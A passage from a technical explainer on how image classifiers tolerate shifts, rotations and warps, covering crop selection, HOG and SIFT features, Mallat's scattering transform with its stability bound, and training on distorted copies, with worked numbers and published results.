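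For realistic shifts, Shifman and Weiss prove a limit on how often the choice can change. Let the picture be n pixels wide and the crop k pixels wide, which gives n − k + 1 crop positions in each direction. If the picture can move by up to Δ pixels either way, all its versions together contain n − k + 1 + 2Δ positions, of which n − k + 1 − 2Δ appear in every version. If the highest-scoring crop is in that shared part, every version selects it. If the score is equally likely to peak anywhere,

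chance that no shift changes the answer ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, the bound is (83/87)², or 91%. It falls to 62% for shifts of up to five pixels and 42% for shifts of up to nine.

Shifman and Weiss tried two scores. One multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers and takes the remainder after a division, which makes the result close to random. The other responds to blobs that stand out from their surroundings. Both did better than the bound, because a good classifier often gives the same label to two different crops. With the blob score and ConvNeXt-Large, the share of pictures whose label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift rose from 94.4% to 98.5%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, it rose only from 85.7% to 87.4%.

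The method needs no retraining, but the classifier receives only 39% of the picture's area. Accuracy fell by 4.5 to 5.4 points for the two ConvNeXt models, depending on the model's size and the score used. DINOv2, which was trained on far more pictures, lost about 1.5 points, slightly more than the 1% given in the paper's summary.

For ConvNeXt-Large, this loss cancels most or all of the benefit. The ordinary model was right on 83.5% of pictures and changed its label under some one-pixel shift on 5.7%, so its worst-case accuracy is at least 77.8%, assuming both figures describe the same kind of pictures. With crop selection, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the new ordinary accuracy of 78.9%. So the method raised worst-case accuracy by at most about one point, and may have lowered it by several. It makes more sense where a stable answer matters more than a correct one, or where the classifier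 loses little accuracy on smaller crops.

A larger crop reduces the loss but weakens the guarantee. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the program selects the usual 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel photograph. But that leaves only 33 crop positions in each direction, and the bound for one-pixel shifts drops from 91% to 78%.

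## Directional and gradient features

Before learned filters became standard, engineers designed image features by hand and trained only the classifier that used them. Three of the most successful designs were the directional features used in handwriting recognition, the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) and histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). All three record the directions of edges in each small area of the image, but only roughly where those edges lie.

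### Gradients, bins and cells

The brightness gradient at a pixel measures how fast the picture gets brighter there, and in which direction. In the simplest version, with f(x, y) for the brightness,

Gx = f(x + 1, y) − f(x − 1, y)

Gy = f(x, y + 1) − f(x, y − 1)

The gradient's strength is √(Gx² + Gy²), and its direction is the angle of the arrow (Gx, Gy). Strong gradients occur at edges and point across them, so a vertical edge has a horizontal gradient.

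The method divides the image into cells, which are square blocks of pixels, and the possible gradient directions into bins. Within each cell, it adds up the gradient strengths of the pixels in each direction bin. The classifier receives these totals instead of the pixel values.

Adding up the votes blurs position, as average pooling does, but it loses less than blurring the picture itself. Suppose a black cell of 8 by 8 pixels is crossed by a white stroke two pixels wide. The cell's average brightness is 0.25 whether the stroke is vertical or horizontal, but the gradient totals differ. With a vertical stroke, four pixels in each of the eight rows have a horizontal gradient of strength 1, which puts 32 in the bin for horizontal gradients and nothing in the bin for vertical ones. With a horizontal stroke, the totals are reversed.

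The information is kept because the program measures the strength of each gradient before adding. Strengths are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and separate bins stop different directions from mixing. Raw gradient values do cancel, because the gradient points right on the left side of the stroke and left on the right side. The values in each row are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which add up to zero. Blurring the picture first causes the same cancellation.

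In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Dalal and Triggs's HOG detector found 89% of the people in its test pictures at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 windows examined. When they first smoothed the pictures with a Gaussian blur two pixels wide, it found only 80%.

A classifier that compares gradients can be much more accurate if it allows them to shift slightly. In 1997, Edelman, Intrator and Poggio tested a model of the brain's complex cells on computer-generated objects and animals rotated by 20 degrees in depth. Accuracy was 35% when the gradients were compared position by position and 94% when they could shift within a small area.

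### A two-pixel shift and a ten-degree turn

Suppose the cells are 8 pixels wide and the bins 20 degrees wide. A short piece of edge with a strength of 12 lies at the centre of cell A. Its gradient points at 30 degrees, the centre of the bin from 20 to 40 degrees.

Soft assignment divides the vote between the nearest cells and the nearest bins according to how close their centres are:

share of a cell = 1 − (distance from its centre) / 8

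share of a bin = 1 − (angle from its centre) / 20

The table shows where the vote goes when the edge moves towards cell B, the neighbour on the right, or turns on the spot.

| Change | Cell A, 30° bin | Cell A, 50° bin | Cell B, 30° bin | Cell B, 50° bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift by 2 pixels | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Turn by 10° | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn by 20° | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
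| Shift by 2 pixels and turn by 10° | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The shift moves a quarter of the vote, so the new totals are a Euclidean distance of 4.2 from the old ones. The 10-degree turn gives a distance of 8.5. Turns of 20 and 80 degrees both give 17, because the turned edge then shares no bin with the original. The features are therefore partly robust to small changes but not to large ones.

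Without soft assignment, the whole vote would go to one cell. A two-pixel shift would then leave the vote in the same cell for three out of four starting positions and move all of it to another cell for the fourth. With soft assignment, every two-pixel shift causes a small change instead.

This sharing between cells is also an early form of the fix that Zhang later made to pooling. The shares fall linearly with distance from a cell's centre, so computing them amounts to applying a triangular blur and then keeping every eighth position. Zhang's filter [1, 2, 1]/4 is the same triangle for a spacing of two. The shares add up to one, so shifting the picture doesn't change the total for each direction as long as the edges remain in the frame.

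Rotating a whole picture changes the features more than turning one edge in place, because the edges also move. An edge 28 pixels from the centre moves about 4.9 pixels in a 10-degree rotation. If it moves straight towards the next cell, about 60% of its vote shifts to that cell, and half of the vote also changes bin.

### Chaincode and gradient direction features

Kimura and Shridhar used direction-sensitive features to read handwritten digits in *Handwritten Numerical Recognition Based on Multiple Algorithms* (1991). Two later versions of these features became especially successful, and *Improving Offline Handwritten Digit Recognition Using Concavity-Based Features* (Karic and Martinovic, 2013) describes how to build both.

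Chaincode features need a black-and-white image. The program follows the outline of the character and gives each outline pixel one of eight codes for the direction of the next pixel. It then lays a 5 by 5 grid over the image and counts how often each code occurs in each zone, which gives 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 numbers. Some versions count opposite directions together and produce only 100 numbers.

Although the eight codes are 45 degrees apart, they can represent the angles in between, because a slanted line produces a mixture of codes. An outline that rises at 20 degrees has about 36 diagonal steps for every 64 horizontal ones, and the proportions change gradually as the line tilts.

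Gradient direction features use the same grid and also have 200 numbers. Karic and Martinovic blur the black-and-white image very slightly to create some grey, then compute gradients with the Sobel filter, which combines brightness differences from three neighbouring rows or columns. They split each gradient into arrows along the two nearest of eight standard directions. For example, a gradient of strength 10 at 30 degrees becomes an arrow of 3.7 at 0 degrees and one of 7.1 at 45 degrees, which add up to the original. They then take the square root of each total to bring the values closer to a bell curve.

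The zones in both versions have hard borders. Each zone is 5.6 pixels wide in a 28-pixel image, so a two-pixel sideways shift moves a piece of outline into another zone about a third of the time.

### SIFT and the dominant direction

SIFT finds the same object in different photographs. It selects keypoints, which are small distinctive spots, and estimates the size of each one. Then it describes the area around each keypoint with a grid of gradient histograms.

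Before it builds the grid, SIFT sorts the gradients around the keypoint by direction into 36 bins of 10 degrees each. The highest peak becomes the dominant direction, and SIFT measures all positions and angles relative to it. If the photograph turns by 40 degrees, the dominant direction turns with it, and the description stays nearly the same. This removes the 20-degree limit in the example above, as long as SIFT finds the same peak again.

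When two peaks are nearly equal, a small change in the image can alter which one is higher. SIFT therefore makes an extra description for every other peak that is at least 80% as high as the highest. About 15% of keypoints get more than one description. In tests with randomly rotated and resized photographs, the dominant direction was still accurate to within 15 degrees in about 95% of cases with 10% pixel noise added.

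SIFT's grid covers 16 by 16 sample points, divided into 4 by 4 cells with 8 directions each, so a description is a vector of 128 numbers. The directions cover the full circle, so SIFT distinguishes a change from dark to light from the reverse. It uses soft assignment for both position and direction, and gives less weight to gradients far from the keypoint. To limit the effect of lighting, it scales the vector to length one, lowers any number above 0.2 to 0.2, and scales the vector to length one again.

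SIFT's choice of 4 by 4 cells is based on tests with artificially tilted photographs. With a surface tilted by 50 degrees and 4% noise added, SIFT had to find each keypoint's match among 40,000 others. A single large cell did very badly because too many places in the photographs had similar histograms. Matching improved up to 4 by 4 cells with 8 directions, but larger grids or more directions could make it worse by making the description more sensitive to the tilt.

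SIFT copes with larger distortions by combining keypoints. Each keypoint's description only has to tolerate the distortion in its own small area. The program then looks for one affine map, v′ = Mv + b, that fits the movement of all the matched points. The map has six unknown numbers and each match supplies two equations, so three matches are enough to calculate it. The program uses further matches to check the result. It can recognise a toy that is turned, enlarged and half hidden behind other objects. It works for textured flat surfaces tilted by up to about 50 degrees, but only up to about 30 degrees for solid objects, because their visible sides change as they turn.

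### HOG and contrast normalisation

Dalal and Triggs designed HOG to find standing people, so it does not compute a dominant direction. It divides a window of 64 by 128 pixels into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, each with nine 20-degree bins for gradient direction. The bins cover only half a circle because opposite gradients count as the same direction. A dark coat against a bright wall therefore gives the same totals as a bright coat against a dark wall.

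Contrast still affects the size of the totals, since doubling it doubles every vote. HOG corrects for this in blocks of 2 by 2 cells. If v is the list of 36 totals in a block, the normalised list is

v / √(‖v‖² + ε²)

where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of v, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero in empty areas. Doubling v also doubles its length, so the result hardly changes.

The blocks overlap by half, so 7 fit across the window and 15 down it. Each block contributes 36 numbers, which gives 7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780 in all. The window has only 128 cells, or 1,152 totals, but most cells belong to four blocks, so their totals are repeated, normalised separately for each block.

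Dalal and Triggs found that HOG must record gradient directions finely but can record positions coarsely. Detection improved as they increased the number of direction bins to about nine, and more bins made little difference. Cells 6 to 8 pixels wide worked best, which is about the width of an arm or leg in their pictures. These tests used ordinary photographs of people in various poses, so they measure tolerance to natural variation, not to a shift or rotation of known size.

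### Tests on handwriting

Liu, Nakashima, Sako and Fujisawa tested ten sets of features with eight classifiers on three databases of handwritten digits. According to Karic and Martinovic, gradient and chaincode features did best overall. The most accurate classifier was a support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

Karic and Martinovic repeated part of the comparison on a black-and-white version of MNIST. A support vector machine with gradient features alone had an error rate of 0.68%. They also tried adding measurements that describe the hollows in a digit. Chaincode features had an error rate of 1.00% even with the best of these measurements. Adding such measurements to the gradient features lowered the error rate only to 0.67%, a difference of one test image in 10,000.

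Even with good features, classifiers still needed many training examples. With 1,893 training digits instead of 60,000, the error rate of the best combination rose from 0.67% to 1.66%. Differences between collections also remained a problem. When Karic and Martinovic added digits from MNIST and a postal database to the training set for a third collection, called DIGITS, the error rate on DIGITS went up. They suspect the DIGITS images had been prepared differently.

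Surinta, Karaaba and colleagues (2015) compared local gradient features with raw pixels on Thai, Bangla and Latin handwriting in *Recognition of handwritten characters using local gradient feature descriptors*. They resized every character to the same size, so they could skip SIFT's search for keypoints and describe the whole character with a single grid, which produced 128 numbers. Their version of HOG used a 6 by 6 grid of cells with nine bins each, which produced 324 numbers, compared with 784 or 1,296 pixels in the raw images.

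They used a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the stored examples closest to the input by Euclidean distance and chooses their most common label. The table gives the accuracy on separate test images.

| Accuracy (%) | Neighbours, pixels | Neighbours, HOG | Neighbours, SIFT | Vector machine, pixels | Vector machine, HOG | Vector machine, SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
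| Thai characters | 82.9 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Thai digits | 86.5 | 93.7 | 97.8 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Bangla characters | 46.1 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 60.0 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| Bangla digits | 89.9 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 94.9 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Latin characters | 90.5 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Latin digits | 96.3 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 98.3 |

The nearest-neighbour columns show the features' contribution most directly, because that classifier only measures distances. Replacing pixels with SIFT features raised accuracy on Bangla characters by more than 23 points. The Bangla images vary widely in writing style, often have noisy backgrounds, and include only about 100 training examples per class. With a support vector machine, SIFT reduced the error rate on Thai digits from 11.5% to 2.1%.

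Latin digits are the exception. The nearest-neighbour classifier misread ten more of the 880 test images with HOG than with raw pixels. This difference may be chance, since HOG was six points ahead when Surinta and colleagues tested on held-out parts of the training set instead.

With different numbers of cells and bins, HOG did best at 324 numbers out of five sizes between 81 and 729, and nine bins did slightly better than eighteen. This fits the results for people and for tilted photographs, where a finer description eventually stopped helping. SIFT's small lead over HOG is harder to interpret because the two versions differ in cells, bins, blurring and pixel weighting.

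All of these handwriting tests used only natural variation, from 150 writers for the Thai characters and 251 for the Latin ones. None of the researchers shifted or rotated the test images by a known amount, and resizing had already removed much of the variation in size and position. The results therefore show that directional features tolerate differences between people's handwriting, but they don't measure consistency or worst-case accuracy.

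The reason these features work so well is also less clear than the arithmetic suggests. In *Why directional features work well?*, Sakano and Yamada (2008) rebuilt images from lists of directional features and proposed that the features work because of a linear structure. They conceded that their hypothesis contained a logical inconsistency and lacked experimental support.

### Why learned features took over

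Hand-designed methods remained competitive on handwritten digits for a long time. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) collected published error rates on MNIST. Classifying each image by its nearest stored example, using raw pixels, gave an error rate of 3.5%. The two best single systems tied at 0.42%: a support vector machine from Hitachi with careful preprocessing, and Simard and colleagues' convolutional network, trained on distorted copies of the digits.

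Another method in the collection used gradients without adding them up in cells. For each pixel of a new digit, it searched a small area of a stored digit for the best match, comparing the gradients in a 3 by 3 window around each pixel. It chose the label from the three nearest stored digits and had an error rate of 0.54%. Keysers calculated a 92% probability that the convolutional network was really better than this method, below the usual standard of 95%. Keysers thought the choice of classifier mattered less than having some way to handle variation, which all the leading systems had.

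Convolutional networks then became more accurate than classifiers that used hand-designed features. Surinta and colleagues cite a group of 35 convolutional networks that had an error rate of 0.23% on MNIST in 2012, close to the estimated human rate of 0.2%. The gap between networks and hand-designed features was much larger on photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on SIFT and other hand-designed features.

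A convolutional network can carry out nearly the same steps as HOG. Its first filters often become edge detectors, the ReLU keeps positive and negative responses from cancelling, and pooling adds up or selects responses within a small area. But the network can adjust every filter to the task, and it repeats the process over many layers. This lets it detect a corner or an eye from the arrangement of edges before it discards more of their positions. HOG discards position after one round of edge detection, so the classifier can use only the information that remains. *Cascaded Heterogeneous Convolutional Neural Networks for Handwritten Digit Recognition* credits the success of convolutional networks to features learned without a hand-designed extractor. Wavelet scattering, the subject of the next section, also repeats the process in layers but keeps the filters fixed.

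Neural networks needed more data and computation than hand-designed features. One network from the 2011 digit work took between one and six hours to train on a graphics processor. Surinta and colleagues chose gradient features partly because they wanted good accuracy from few examples without such training. Some researchers still develop hand-designed features for small digit collections for similar reasons.

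Learned features were more accurate than histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), but accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, as Engstrom and colleagues showed with a worst-case test of a digit network. HOG would probably have failed that test too, unless its classifier had also trained on rotated digits. The test's largest shift, 3 pixels, moves half of an edge's vote out of a 6-pixel cell, and its largest rotation, 30 degrees, is one and a half times the width of a 20-degree direction bin.

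## Wavelet features with a proven limit on distortion

The scattering transform is a convolutional network whose filters are fixed wavelets, which are short waves that fade out on every side. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) proved that a small, smooth distortion can change the transform's features only slightly. HOG and SIFT also tolerate small distortions, but neither has a proven limit on how much its features can change. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) later used the scattering transform to classify images.

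### Why Fourier magnitudes fail

Any picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. The Fourier transform gives each wave's strength (its magnitude) and position (its phase). A cyclic shift changes only the phases, so a classifier that receives only the magnitudes is invariant to such shifts.

Stretching a picture changes its frequencies. Suppose a picture contains stripes at 40 cycles per image width. A 5% stretch widens the stripes and lowers their frequency to about 38 cycles. If each Fourier band is 1 cycle wide, the stripes now fall in a different band, and the lists of magnitudes before and after the stretch have almost nothing in common. A coarse pattern at 4 cycles shifts by only 0.2 cycles and mostly stays in its band. Mallat shows that the change in the magnitudes grows with the stretch multiplied by the frequency, so even a tiny stretch greatly changes the magnitudes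 if the pattern is fine enough.

A wavelet responds to a range of frequencies, and the range is wider for finer wavelets. If the wavelet centred on 40 cycles has a band 20 cycles wide, from 30 to 50, the stripes are still well inside it when the stretch moves them from 40 to 38. The wavelet centred on 4 cycles then has a band 2 cycles wide, and the same stretch moves a pattern there by 0.2 cycles. Both patterns move by a tenth of the band, so the stretch has about the same small effect at every scale. But a single wavelet with such a wide band can't distinguish 38 cycles from 42.

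Aligning the picture to a reference point removes shifts, but Bruna and Mallat prove that it leaves fine detail as unstable under a stretch as the Fourier magnitudes are. The same objection applies to Shifman and Weiss's crop selection, which also chooses a reference point from the picture's content.

### From picture to features

The scattering transform has four steps:

1. **Filter.** Convolve the picture with wavelets in several directions and sizes, each size twice as wide as the last. Bruna and Mallat used six directions. Every wavelet comes in two versions, a quarter of a cycle apart, which give responses a and b at each position.
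2. **Take the modulus.** Combine the two responses into √(a² + b²), the steady measure of pattern strength described in the section on pooling.
3. **Average.** Blur each map with a window about 2^J pixels wide, where J is a whole number chosen in advance, and keep roughly one value per window.
4. **Repeat.** Apply the wavelets again to the unblurred maps from step 2, then take the modulus and average.

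The output consists of the averages from both layers and a blurred copy of the picture itself.

The modulus is necessary because a wavelet's weights add up to zero, so averaging its raw responses over a large area gives zero for every picture. Bruna and Mallat also show that, apart from a constant phase, only the modulus meets three requirements: it gives the same result whether it comes before or after a warp, preserves the total energy (the sum of squared values) and never increases the difference between two inputs.

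The averages from the first layer are close to SIFT's totals, and they lose the same kind of information. Suppose the picture contains one wave at 40 cycles and another, half as strong, at 44, both within one wavelet's band. The waves reinforce each other in some places and partly cancel in others, so the modulus rises and falls four times across the picture, between half and one and a half times its average level. Averaging removes this variation, but a second-layer wavelet centred on 4 cycles detects it, and the strength of its response depends on how strong the second wave is.

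The second layer matters more as the window grows. Bruna and Mallat measured the energy in each layer's features for a collection of photographs. With 8-pixel windows, the second layer held only 1.5% of the energy, because the blurred picture and the first layer had captured nearly all of it. With 128-pixel windows, the second layer held 22%. A third layer would have added less than 4%, so they used only two layers.

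### The bound

Write x for the picture and τ(u) for the displacement at position u. The distorted picture is x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)), and S(x) is the list of all its scattering features. For pictures of limited size, Mallat's theorem gives

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (max|τ| / 2^J + max|∇τ| + max|Hτ|)

- ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, so the left side is the distance between the two lists of features.
- max|τ| is the largest displacement in pixels, and 2^J is the width of the averaging window.
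- max|∇τ| is the fastest rate at which the displacement changes from one pixel to the next. It is zero for a shift.
- max|Hτ| measures how quickly that rate itself changes. It is zero for every affine map.
- m is the number of kinds of feature, which is 3 for the blurred picture and two layers.
- C is a constant that depends on the wavelets and the size of the picture, but not on the distortion.

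For a one-pixel shift, only the first term matters. A 5% horizontal stretch of a 224-pixel-wide picture moves the left and right edges by 5.6 pixels each, and the displacement changes by 0.05 per pixel. The table gives the value of the bracketed expression.

| Window (pixels) | One-pixel shift | Stretch, first term | Stretch, second term | Stretch, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.750 |
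| 32 | 0.031 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.225 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.094 |

Widening the window makes the effect of a shift as small as desired, but it can't reduce the bracket for the stretch below 0.05. Mallat also shows that such a stretch must change the features by at least 2.5% of ‖x‖, so even a better proof couldn't bring the limit below that.

The bound holds for every displacement field that meets its conditions, including one an attacker chooses. The random tests described earlier can't guarantee this.

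### What the bound leaves open

Mallat proves that C exists but does not give its value, and the bound is useful only if C is small enough. The features have the same total energy as the picture, so the two lists can never be much more than 2‖x‖ apart. For the stretch with a 128-pixel window, C m times the bracket is 0.28C, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only if C is below about 7. With an 8-pixel window, C would have to be below 0.9. The theorem does show that halving the displacement everywhere halves the limit on the change.

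The distortion also has to be mild. Mallat requires max|∇τ| to be at most 1/2, but according to a footnote in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015), the proof needs 1/4 for images. A limit of 1/4 allows rotations of up to about 14 degrees, less than half the 30 degrees in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. Mallat notes that larger values of max|∇τ| are possible if C grows.

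Stability also depends on how smooth the displacement field is. According to *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026), stability holds for fields somewhat rougher than Mallat assumed, but fails for fields so rough that they have no well-defined rate of change. Simard and colleagues' elastic warps come close to that roughness when they use almost no blur. *Random dyadic shift scattering* (2026), which studies a variant for one-dimensional signals, assumes only that the displacement has a continuous rate of change of at most 1/2.

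The theorem limits how far a distortion can move the features, but it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose a classifier scores each class by a weighted sum of the features, with a separate weight vector for each class. A distortion can then change the lead of one class over another by at most the distance it moves the features times the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. The label stays the same if the lead is larger than that, but a tiny distortion can change the label of a picture near the boundary between two classes.

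The proof assumes a continuous image and does not cover new scenery entering at the edges. Practical versions also keep only one value per window, which brings back some aliasing. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, dealt with this by training their classifier on randomly placed crops, so its tolerance to shifts was partly learned rather than built into the features.

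### Digits and textures

Bruna and Mallat tested a support vector machine and a second classifier on scattering features. The second classifier described each class by its average features and the main directions in which they vary, then chose the class that fitted best. It suits scattering because a small distortion moves the features nearly in a straight line, and the classifier can ignore movement along the directions it has learned.

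The table shows error rates on MNIST for whichever of the two classifiers did better. The Fourier features are magnitudes measured in small windows. No method used distorted copies of the training images.

| Training digits | Pixels | Fourier | One scattering layer | Two layers | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
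| 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Scattering had the clearest advantage with few training examples, as one would expect if the network has to learn from data what the wavelets provide from the start. With all 60,000 training digits, scattering misclassified only ten fewer of the 10,000 test images than the network did. Its error rate of 0.43% was close to the 0.42% of Simard and colleagues' network, which had trained on distorted copies. The best window was 8 pixels wide, about the largest displacement between digits of the same class.

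The scattering transform is stable to small rotations but not invariant to large ones, so rotated digits were harder to classify. On randomly rotated digits, with 12,000 training examples, its error rate was 4.4%, compared with 8.8% for a convolutional network. In a separate test without the digit 9, rotating both the training and test digits raised the error from 0.8% to 3.3%, while resizing them by up to about 40% raised it only to 1.0%.

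The features did especially well on textures. The CUReT collection has photographs of 61 materials, taken from different angles and in different light. With 46 training pictures per material, two scattering layers had an error rate of 0.2%, compared with 0.5% for one layer and 1% for Fourier magnitudes. The positions of individual threads or pebbles don't matter for this task, so the best window was as wide as the picture. The second layer helps because it can distinguish textures that have the same Fourier magnitudes and nearly the same first-layer averages, but whose details are arranged quite differently.

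These are error rates on ordinary test sets. They show that stable features can also be informative, but they don't measure how often a chosen distortion changes the label.

### Learned layers on ImageNet

Photographs of objects vary in ways that no warp can describe. For example, two chairs may have different numbers of legs. Bruna and Mallat acknowledged this limit and suggested using scattering for the first two layers of a network and learning the later layers.

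Oyallon and colleagues tried this on ImageNet. Their scattering transform turned each photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 1,251 numbers at each. Three learned layers then processed each position separately, and fully connected layers combined the results. The network classified 57.0% of pictures correctly, compared with 56.9% for AlexNet. When they used a ten-layer ResNet on top of the scattering features instead, the correct label was missing from the top five guesses for 11.4% of pictures. They describe this result as comparable to that of the 18-layer ResNet-18.

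Slow computation had been one obstacle to such experiments. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) report that their program for graphics processors cut the processing time for 128 colour pictures of 256 by 256 pixels from 160 seconds to 0.7 seconds. They also found that hybrids beat fully learned networks when training pictures were scarce.

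Later designs needed less learning for the same accuracy. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues beat AlexNet with a classifier and one learned table of patterns on top of the scattering features. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) matched ResNet-18 by learning only how to combine feature maps at each position. But ResNet-18 was no longer among the best networks by then, and *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still describes a significant gap between hybrids and fully learned networks.

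Scattering is still used for specialised images. *Beyond classification* (2026) uses it as the first stage of a network that classifies merging galaxies. The network in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) starts as an exact scattering transform, and training on textures then adjusts its filters. Once the filters change, Mallat's proof no longer automatically applies. In the other hybrids, the proof still covers the scattering features, but the learned layers can magnify the small changes that remain in those features.

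### Are learned networks stable too?

Bruna and Mallat's work suggested that ordinary networks might succeed because training makes them stable to small warps. One way to investigate this is to extend the stability proof to networks without wavelets. According to *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering*, several such proofs first restrict the images, for example to those without very fine detail. These images change little under a small warp anyway, so the network only has to avoid making the change larger.

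Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, separate the design of a network from what it learns. The design determines a fixed, very long list of features Φ(x), and training chooses a function f that combines them. For any such function,

|f(x_τ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖

The second factor has a limit much like Mallat's. The first, the norm ‖f‖, measures how complex the learned function is and also limits how much worse the network can do on new pictures than on its training pictures. A simpler function is therefore more stable and more likely to generalise.

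The theory assumes that each layer blurs its feature maps enough for its sampling interval, and that filters are small relative to the blur before them, but many practical networks subsample with little or no blurring. The analysis extends to networks with ReLUs. However, training does not directly control ‖f‖, so a network can meet all the design conditions and still have a bound too loose to be useful.

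The other approach is to measure trained networks. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini and colleagues compared a network's reaction to smooth random warps τ with its reaction to random noise η of the same Euclidean size:

R = typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

The warps moved pixels by about one position and kept the picture's edges fixed, so no content entered or left. R was about 1 before training. Training usually lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in ResNets and EfficientNets, a later family of convolutional networks, but raised it above 1 in a fully connected network. Adding shifted or warped copies to the training set made only a small difference.

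Across 15 network designs trained on CIFAR-10, the test error followed

error ≈ 0.2 √R

which gives 2% for R = 0.01 and about 6% for R = 0.1. The correlation, on logarithmic scales, was 0.97. For sensitivity to warps alone it was only 0.62. The link was weaker on other collections, at 0.75 for MNIST and 0.74 for a reduced version of ImageNet. On photographs of house numbers, sensitivity to warps alone tracked the error slightly better than R did.

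A low R can simply mean that a network reacts strongly to noise, as the more accurate networks did. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* attributes this to the way ReLUs and pooling interact. Pooling alone would average noise values of +1 and −1 to zero, but a ReLU first turns them into 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, so the noise builds up from layer to layer. R also measures the response to typical warps, whereas Mallat's bound covers the worst one.

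The correlation does not show that stability causes accuracy, and Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, give a reason why the two might arise together. They generated artificial data in which each class consists of parts, each part consists of smaller parts, and empty space lets the parts move a little without changing the label. Networks needed to learn this hierarchy to classify well, and they learned it at the same training-set size at which they learned to ignore the movements. If each part had one empty space to move into, a convolutional network, which uses the same filter weights at every position, needed about 4 times as many examples as without empty space, however many levels the hierarchy had. A network with separate weights at each position needed about twice as many for each level, which compounds to about 32 times as many for five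 levels.

More recent measurements do not show invariance simply building up through the layers. Petrini and colleagues found that R falls steadily with depth in trained networks. *SEIS* (2026) examined a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, scoring invariance and equivariance separately and without comparing them with noise. Equivariance fell steadily with depth, while invariance stayed low through the middle layers and recovered only slightly at the output.

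## Training on distorted copies

Data augmentation changes only the training set, while blurring, pooling and wavelet features change the network or its input. The network trains on shifted, rotated or warped copies of its pictures, each with the label of the original. Simard and colleagues find this attractive because distorting a picture is easy, while writing a rule that recognises it under every distortion can be extremely hard, and a learning algorithm can work out such a rule from examples. The finished network is also no slower, because all the extra computation happens during training.

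Write L(f(x), y) for the error that network f makes on picture x with label y. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small. With augmentation, the quantity to minimise is

average over (x, y) and random T of L(f(Tx), y)

where T is a distortion drawn at random. This rewards correct labels on the copies, but nothing in the formula requires f(Tx) = f(x) for other pictures.

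### Settings for elastic distortion

Simard and colleagues make an elastic warp by blurring random displacements and multiplying them by a strength factor. For 29 by 29 pixel images of digits, a blur of width σ = 4 pixels and a strength factor of α = 34 worked best. When a displacement points outside the picture, the new pixel gets the background value.

The blur shrinks the displacements before the factor of 34 enlarges them. A random value between −1 and 1 has a typical size of 0.58. The blur in effect averages about 4πσ², or 200, of these values, which divides the typical size by √200 and leaves 0.04. Multiplying by 34 then gives only about 1.4 pixels in each direction. The displacement typically changes by 0.24 from one pixel to the next, so most of these warps exceed the limit of 1/4 in Mallat's stability theorem somewhere in the picture.

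A blur of 4 pixels worked best for Simard and colleagues, although they describe it as too variable and a blur of 8 pixels as matching the properties of the hand.

### Error rates on ordinary digits

Simard and colleagues compared their convolutional network with a two-layer fully connected network. The table shows the share of MNIST test digits that each network misclassified.

| Error (%) | No distortion | Affine copies | Elastic copies |
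|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional network | not reported | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Training on elastic copies cut the two-layer network's errors from about 160 digits in 10,000 to about 70. Both networks also made fewer errors with elastic copies than with affine ones, so the wobble of a pen stroke matters as well as its slant and position. The convolutional network still made fewer errors than the two-layer network when trained on the same copies. Simard and colleagues concluded that a fully connected network cannot easily learn which pixels are neighbours, even from a much larger training set.

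The test digits had no artificial distortion, so the table shows only that training on distorted copies helps a network read other people's handwriting. The table doesn't report consistency or worst-case accuracy.

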